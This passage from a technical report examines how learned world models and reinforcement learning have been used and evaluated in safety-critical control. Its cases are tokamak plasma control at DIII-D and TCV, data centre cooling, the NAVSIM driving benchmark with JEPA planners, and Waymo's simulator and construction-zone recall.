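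Neural networks are hard to fit into aviation's rules because DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, expects developers to trace code back to written requirements, and developers can't trace individual weights this way. Verification can fill part of this gap. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark from the aerospace company Collins in which networks estimate how long a mechanical part will last. The verifier has to show that the estimate moves in the right direction when the readings change and stays within an expected range. Collins offered the networks as a realistic case because safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance methods to be approved.

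Under the second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning, published in March 2024, applicants are expected to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training data cover them. The guidance applies to models that developers freeze before approval, so it does not cover an agent that keeps updating its world model in service, as Delgrange proposes. A frozen model also makes conformal calibration easier to defend, because each update to the model or the planner would require new calibration data.

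## What happened on real machines

Two research groups have used learned models of plasma to control real tokamaks, where a bad decision can end an experiment and damage the machine. The evidence from cars is less direct. Researchers have mainly used recordings and simulators to score planners that rank trajectories with a learned model, and Waymo describes its world model as a simulator for testing its cars.

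### Keeping a plasma from tearing

A tearing instability breaks some of the nested magnetic surfaces that confine a plasma, which lets energy escape. It often leads to a disruption, in which the machine loses the plasma altogether. A few disruptions could permanently damage ITER, the large international tokamak now under construction, and its planned operating conditions make tearing especially likely. Physics codes can calculate whether a plasma will tear, but they are far too slow to run during an experiment.

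Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used a learned model instead. They labelled past recordings from DIII-D, the largest magnetic fusion machine in the United States, according to whether the plasma was tearing, and trained a neural network on them. The network takes the plasma's present state and the planned machine settings, and predicts the pressure 25 milliseconds later and a number between 0 and 1, called tearability, which is higher when a tear is more likely.

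A second network, the policy, learned to control the plasma by training on this model's predictions, which is a form of background planning. Each training step started from recorded measurements and looked only one prediction ahead, so errors could not build up along a simulated sequence. The policy's inputs are five measurements (density, temperature, rotation, pressure and the twist of the magnetic field) at 33 points between the centre of the plasma and its edge. It sets the total power of the heating beams and the triangularity, a measure of how D-shaped the plasma's cross-section is. DIII-D's existing control system turns these two commands into coil currents and the power of each beam.

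The reward for each action is

R = β_N, if T < k
R = k − T, otherwise

Here β_N is the predicted pressure on a normalised scale, T is the predicted tearability and k is a threshold that the researchers chose. Suppose k is 0.5 and the policy can choose between three actions:

| Action | Predicted pressure | Predicted tearability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.7 | 0.10 | 1.7 |
| Moderate | 2.0 | 0.45 | 2.0 |
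| Aggressive | 2.3 | 0.55 | −0.05 |

The moderate action wins. As with the compromise plan for passing the van, no weighted sum could select it.

Unlike the smooth minimums used for plasma shape, the reward ignores tearability below the threshold. A tearability of 0.1 earns no more than one of 0.45, so the reward encourages the policy to work close to the threshold, where a small error matters most. Seo and colleagues estimated that a 10% error in measuring the density changes the tearability by about 20%, which is enough to push the moderate action past the threshold. The reward also has no penalty for uncertain predictions.

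### Three thresholds, three discharges

The team ran the experiments under conditions similar to ITER's. In one discharge, a standard controller held the pressure at 2.3. A large tear appeared 2.6 seconds in, and the plasma disrupted half a second later. When the researchers ran the learned model on the recordings afterwards, it gave about 200 milliseconds' warning. A standard controller with a pressure target of 1.7 kept the plasma stable. The researchers then tried policies trained with three different thresholds.

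| Threshold k | What the policy did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Kept tearability below 0.2 until 5 seconds | Large instability at 5.5 seconds, then a disruption |
| 0.5 | Changed beam power and shape before tearability reached the threshold | No disruption, and more pressure over the whole discharge than the standard controller at 1.7 |
| 0.7 | Raised the pressure early, after which tearability stayed around 0.7 | No disruption |

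The most cautious policy failed because its training environment left out a minimum on beam power, so the policy never learned to leave room to cut the power. The model forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the policy tried to cut the power, but it was already at the minimum. The researchers had set this minimum separately, to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state. A car's planner would have the same problem if it learned to rely on full braking and the car's software then limited the brakes.

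Tearability is better read as a risk score than as a probability, so a threshold that works on one machine may mean something different on another. In the run with k = 0.7, the plasma lasted until the planned end of the discharge. If 0.7 were a 70% chance of a tear in the next 25 milliseconds, the plasma would almost certainly have torn within a tenth of a second.

The ranking of the three thresholds is only suggestive, because each was tested in one discharge. Seo and colleagues also compared discharges from before and after the new controller took over in the session. All but one of the earlier discharges disrupted, but only two of the later ones did. This comparison makes the controller look better than it should, because the earlier group includes attempts in which the plasma tore before the controller had started. However, one of the two later disruptions followed a loss of plasma-current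 control unrelated to the policy. Tearability jumped above the threshold when the current dropped, and the policy brought it back down, but the plasma eventually disrupted for lack of current.

In a further test on 1,000 recorded situations, the policy lowered the predicted tearability in 98.6% of the unstable ones and raised the predicted pressure in 90.7% of the stable ones. These predictions come from the same model the policy trained on, so the results are evidence that the training worked but can't reveal errors in the model.

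The U.S. Department of Energy's *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma* (2025) covers the same experiments but misleadingly describes the training as taking place in a simulation of plasma physics. The simulation was a neural network fitted to recordings, and its developers call it a black box that does not show why a tear is coming.

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) used a physics simulator to train controllers to hold the plasma's shape and position in DIII-D. The equations for this task are well known and fast enough to solve during training. The controllers read magnetic sensors directly and sent commands to 18 coils every 250 microseconds. They worked from the first discharge without further tuning, but one of the first batch let the plasma's outer edge drift towards the wall when the heating was stronger than in its training case. The researchers then changed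 how the simulator treated temperature and density and trained again over a wide range of pressures. The second batch showed no visible drift when the heating power varied, and one of its controllers kept the average shape error under 1.2 centimetres in most discharges. A known model can therefore also fail outside the conditions its users planned for, but here the researchers could find the assumption responsible and change it.

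### Shutting a plasma down at TCV

At the end of a pulse, operators reduce the plasma's current and energy. This phase, called the ramp-down, is risky because it pushes the plasma towards several limits at once. One is a limit on density, and the Greenwald fraction is the ratio of the plasma's density to that limit, the highest density it can usually sustain. The limit falls in proportion to the current, so halving the current without reducing the plasma's density or size doubles the fraction. At the Joint European Torus (JET), raising the current by about 15% increased the share of pulses that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%, and most disruptions came during the ramp-down.

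Existing simulators handle the ramp-down badly, because many quantities change quickly and physicists lack good equations for some of them. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, built a model that combines simple physics with small neural networks. Its equation for the stored energy W is

dW/dt = −W/τ + heating by the plasma current − radiated power + external heating

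The energy confinement time, τ, measures how quickly the plasma loses its energy. The model calculates τ from a standard type of formula involving the current, density, heating power and shape, and a neural network then multiplies the result by a number between 0.75 and 1.25. This keeps τ within a plausible range even in unfamiliar states, where an unconstrained network could predict almost anything, as when a planner made a simulated humanoid float.

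This structure is the main reason the model needed little data. Earlier models of plasma dynamics built from unstructured networks often used thousands of pulses, while Wang and colleagues trained on 311 and checked the predictions on another 131. They then adjusted only the confinement formulas, using 44 pulses at lower current, which were too few to set any aside for checking. Only five recorded ramp-downs came from the high-performance conditions of interest, and all five were incomplete. On the 131 pulses used for checking, the model predicted most of the important quantities to within tens of percent in 95% of cases, but the errors in the remaining 5% could be large.

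### The reward and its limits

The researchers wanted the current to fall to 40 kiloamperes and the energy to 0.5 kilojoules as quickly as possible without a disruption. Until the plasma reaches this goal, the reward at each step is

r = −5 − (current) − (stored energy) − 1,000 × (soft limits broken) − 50,000 × (hard limits broken)

with current and energy in scaled units.

| Quantity | Soft limit | Hard limit |
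|---|---|---|
| Greenwald fraction | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Inverse of the safety factor, which measures the twist of the magnetic field near the plasma's edge | 0.313 | 0.5 |
| Poloidal beta, the plasma's pressure relative to the magnetic field that its own current produces | 1.75 | none |
| Growth rate of vertical drift | 750 per second | none |

The penalty for breaking a soft limit for one step equals 200 steps of the fixed time penalty, and the penalty for breaking a hard limit equals 10,000. The researchers used two levels because some of these quantities are only loosely related to disruptions, and they didn't want to forbid a good ramp-down over a doubtful warning sign. Each penalty applies only if the estimated probability of breaking the limit is above 5%, because a trajectory that never broke any limit in any simulation would probably be very slow.

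The researchers then used reinforcement learning to search for a trajectory, which is a schedule for the current, the beam power and two measures of the plasma's size and shape. The model could simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs per second on one graphics processor, so they could test every schedule under many random variations in the starting state and in the physics, such as how much power the plasma radiates. They programmed the finished schedules into TCV's control system by hand.

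### A disruption caused by a small gap error

The plasma disrupted at about 80 kiloamperes in two ramp-downs with the old schedule. The first optimised schedule reached the goal before the plasma disrupted, but the plasma did not follow its planned shape. The team used two more pulses to work on the cause, a fault in older control software.

With that fixed, the next pulse disrupted because the plasma drifted vertically out of position. The model had predicted that the drift would grow at a tolerable rate. In the experiment, the gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the plan, and the growth rate rose about tenfold. The optimiser had found a schedule that was good only if the control system followed it exactly, and its training had not accounted for control errors.

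The researchers added random gap errors to the training simulations and optimised again. The new schedule kept the plasma closer to the outer wall, which probably helped to stabilise it. A later pulse had similar gap errors, but its growth rate did not rise as much. With no gap error, the old schedule was more stable than the new one, so a comparison in simulations without gap errors would have favoured the schedule that failed.

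Arumugam and colleagues got a similar benefit in small random environments by planning as though some of the agent's actions would be random. The TCV fix is more specific, because the team first had to identify which error mattered. Several of the other random variations were also guesses the researchers added after a problem appeared in an experiment.

### Twenty per cent more current

Wang and colleagues retrained the model and the schedules between experimental days, which took under ten hours on one processor. For the last test, they raised the starting current by about 20%, from 140 to 170 kiloamperes. TCV had no recorded ramp-down from these conditions. The model had to forecast the pulse before anyone ran it.

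Both attempts ended with the current below the goal. In one, the measurements largely stayed within the predicted range, and most of the error came from poor control of the plasma's shape. In the other, a heating beam failed and the plasma began the ramp-down with a tearing instability. The training had included neither problem, and the plasma left the predicted range but did not disrupt. That pulse succeeded partly by luck, and the researchers say future designs should cover more kinds of failure.

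The last five pulses all ended at low current and energy. This is encouraging, but the experiment compared only nine optimised pulses with five earlier ramp-downs in similar conditions. The improvement in stored energy at the end of the plasma was statistically significant. The improvement in current was significant only without the two pulses spent on the software fault (p = 0.024, against 0.12 with them). Tokamak conditions, such as the state of the wall, also change from day to day, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

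### What designing offline avoids

The DIII-D policy chose its actions during the discharge from live measurements. The TCV schedule depended only on time, and all the learning happened beforehand. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes their TCV method easier to use on future tokamaks where safety is critical.

There are good reasons to agree. Engineers can check a finished schedule against the machine's limits and refuse to run it. No neural network has to respond within milliseconds, and a faulty sensor can't push a network into a state it never saw in training. TCV's ordinary feedback controllers, whose behavior engineers already know, still correct small deviations from the schedule. A mistake like the missing beam-power limit at DIII-D would also be easier to notice, because the schedule would show less power than the machine allows.

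However, a schedule can't react. When the current slipped at DIII-D, the policy responded and reduced the tearability, whereas the TCV schedule continued unchanged after the beam failed. Wang and colleagues suggest real-time adjustments or a library of prepared schedules as next steps. Offline design doesn't correct the model either. The gap error caused a disruption even though people could inspect the schedule first. A schedule is hardly an option for a car, because nobody can write one for a drive before knowing where the van will be.

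The TCV schedules were fairly simple, and the researchers think a human expert with access to the same simulator might have found similar ones. If so, most of the benefit came from the learned model and its speed rather than from reinforcement learning.

### Cooling a data centre

Some industrial problems need a much simpler model. *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (Lazic et al., 2018) describes a controller for the fans and water valves that cool a server floor at Google. Its learned model was linear, so each prediction was a weighted sum of recent measurements and control settings, and a few hours of careful exploration gave enough data to fit it. Fixed limits kept the fans and valves within a safe range. The controller was more efficient than the existing ones. Conditions on a server floor change slowly enough for the controller to correct a poor prediction at the next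 measurement, but a car approaching a van may not have time to do so.

### How NAVSIM scores a drive

Researchers commonly compare driving planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real drives. A planner receives camera images, the car's recent motion and a command such as "left", and returns a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simple simulator then moves the car along the trajectory. In the first version, described in *NAVSIM* (2024), a collision that was the car's fault or a departure from the drivable area reduced the score to 0. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, extended the formula:

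score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The four multiplied terms penalize collisions (NC), leaving the drivable area (DAC), driving in the wrong direction (DDC) and running a red light (TLC). Each is 1 if the car obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't, although NC and DDC can also be ½. The weighted average covers progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and two measures of comfort (HC and EC).

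A trajectory that passes the van safely but breaks the lane-keeping rule scores 14/16, or 0.88, if it gets full marks elsewhere. One that waits behind the van and gets a progress score of 0.2 earns 0.75. One that passes the van with two wheels on the verge, outside the drivable area, scores 0 however smooth and quick it is.

The score does not count a violation if the human driver in the recording committed it too. Cao and colleagues introduced this filter partly for cases like the van, where a careful driver may briefly use the opposite lane. The filter also removes the penalty for a planner's real mistake if the human made the same one.

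A single four-second trajectory doesn't test whether the car can recover from its own errors. The newer version therefore adds a second stage that uses artificial images, generated before the test, of what the car would see from positions up to 2 metres to either side of the human's path. Positions closer to where the planner's first trajectory ended count more. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score explained 80% of the variation in results from a full simulation in which each decision affects the next, compared with 70% for the best single-stage score.

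### Ranking trajectories with a world model

*AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a car could plan with a JEPA world model and no policy. The model takes two seconds of images from the front camera. For each of 256 candidate trajectories, it predicts, in eight half-second steps, the embedding of the camera image four seconds later. The planner picks the trajectory whose predicted embedding is closest to that of a goal image, much as V-JEPA 2 does for a robot arm.

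The goal image was the photograph that the real car took four seconds later. Zhu and colleagues chose it to measure the world model apart from any policy. A car on the road would not have this image, so the scores below are not those of a complete driving system. They come from all 12,146 test scenes, using the first stage of the benchmark.

| Candidate trajectories | Time per decision | Score with safety terms | Score without them | Scenes failing the drivable-area check |
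|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.8 s | 67.3 | 84.1 | 18% |
| 1,024 | 2.5 s | 70.5 | 85.5 | 16% |
| 8,192 | 18.2 s | 72.9 | 86.5 | 14% |

The planner scored well without the multiplied safety terms but lost between 14 and 17 points with them, mostly because its trajectories left the drivable area. Collisions were less of a problem, with a sub-score of about 95 for 256 candidates. The planner's only objective was to match the goal image, with no term for kerbs. With 256 candidates, its trajectories ended on average 1.1 metres to one side of where the human driver's did. A car in an ordinary lane usually has less than a metre to spare on each side, so errors of this size easily take it off the road.

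Comparing more candidates improved every column except time, so a longer search did not appear to make decisions worse here. This is probably because the candidates come from a fixed set of ordinary driving trajectories, which leaves the search few ways to exploit the model with strange manoeuvres. But at 25 metres per second, the car would travel 455 metres while the planner compared all 8,192 candidates. Even in 0.8 seconds it would travel 20 metres, although two earlier JEPA models needed more than 90 seconds. The planner is faster than those models because it compresses each image to a sixteenth as many patches before planning.

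On a subset of 100 scenes, the version whose trajectories ended closest to the human's did not have the best driving score. Zhu and colleagues suggest that 100 scenes may be too few, or that training on distances between embeddings suits the distance measure better than the driving score, which would be another case of objective mismatch.

They also used part of the trained world model in an ordinary network that copies human drivers. This raised the network's score from 80.2 to 85.4 without planning or an image of the future. So in this study, the world model was more useful for pretraining a policy than for choosing trajectories.

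Other planners address the safety terms directly. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) predicts each candidate's collision risk, compliance with traffic rules and comfort, and ranks the candidates by these predictions. It scored 87.8. *ActWorld-JEPA* (November 2026) reports 91.6, but the two scores are probably not comparable. Their sub-scores differ by at most 0.4 points, which could hardly produce a gap of 3.8. Zhu and colleagues mark Drive-JEPA's score as predating a correction to the benchmark's human filter, which raised the score of another planner, WA-JEPA, from 88.0 to 91.7.

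In the more demanding two-stage test, which uses a harder set of scenes, ActWorld-JEPA scored 42.7 and Drive-JEPA scored 37.7. ActWorld-JEPA's collision sub-score was 95.8 on the recorded images and 86.7 on the artificial ones, which show the road from positions off the human's path. A planner that drives well from positions on the human's path may be much less safe a few seconds after its own mistake.

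### Do the scores predict driving?

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Bosch, compared the published NAVSIM (first version) and Bench2Drive scores of eight planners. Bench2Drive runs the planner over 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, so each decision affects what comes next. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. An older measure, the distance between the planned and the human trajectory, had no significant correlation with driving performance in a similar comparison of seven planners.

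The agreement was weaker for the safety terms. Progress had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the Bench2Drive score, but the collision sub-score had only 0.45. SafeDrive had the best collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision figures of the eight planners and came third on NAVSIM, but it came only fifth in the simulator. The Bosch team attributes this to SafeDrive driving too cautiously and losing points for slowness. This is doubtful because, by their own account, the version of the test behind these figures reports slow driving separately from the main score.

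The low figure for collisions may also be weak evidence about safety. All eight planners had collision sub-scores between 97.8 and 99.5, and chance can easily change rankings within such a narrow range. Eight planners are too few to distinguish 0.45 from 0.83 with any confidence. Both benchmarks are simulations, so neither can show how often a car would crash on a road, where the important measure is the number of crashes over millions of miles.

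### A simulator for testing cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced the Waymo World Model in February (Waymo, 2026). It generates driving scenes as camera images and lidar data (distances measured with lasers). Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a general video world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can change the weather or the road layout, add other road users, or steer the simulated car along a different route from the recorded one. Because Genie 3 learned from a huge range of videos, the simulator can produce scenes that Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado, an elephant or a broken-down truck facing the wrong way across the road.

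Waymo presents this model as a way to prepare and test its driving software, and does not describe the cars as planning with it. If AD-E2E-JEPA's planner trusts a wrong prediction, it takes a bad action at once, whereas an error in Waymo's model would make the driving software look safer or less safe than it is, and engineers would then act on that result. Waymo gives the example of asking whether a car that yielded could safely have driven more confidently. If the simulated traffic makes way more readily than real drivers do, the answer will be yes too often.

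According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation when it announced its use of Genie 3. Realistic images are weak evidence that a simulator is accurate, since the video models in the WorldOracle tests often showed a robot's motion correctly but got the outcome wrong.

### Waymo's construction-zone recall

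A few months later, Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles, all of which could drive on freeways without a driver. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, gives the company's account. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

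Waymo said that its cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, that the software may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. In the second case, a car could have recognised the cones and still driven between them because its software treated another hazard as more urgent. A badly weighted reward can misrank risks in the same way, making squeezing past the van score higher than slowing down.

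The filing does not connect the fault to a learned world model. The cause field is blank, and Waymo does not explain how its software compares one hazard with another. The events began two months after the company announced its simulator, but the filing does not list which tests the software had passed, so the timing is not evidence against the simulator.

Waymo addressed both possible causes by updating the software to recognise freeway construction zones better and to give them a more appropriate priority over other hazards. The cars now also slow down when they detect that they may be in such a zone. The software does not have to be certain for this rule to apply, and a car that slows down by mistake loses only a little time. Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes. It began installing the update on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June, and had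 updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation by 29 June.
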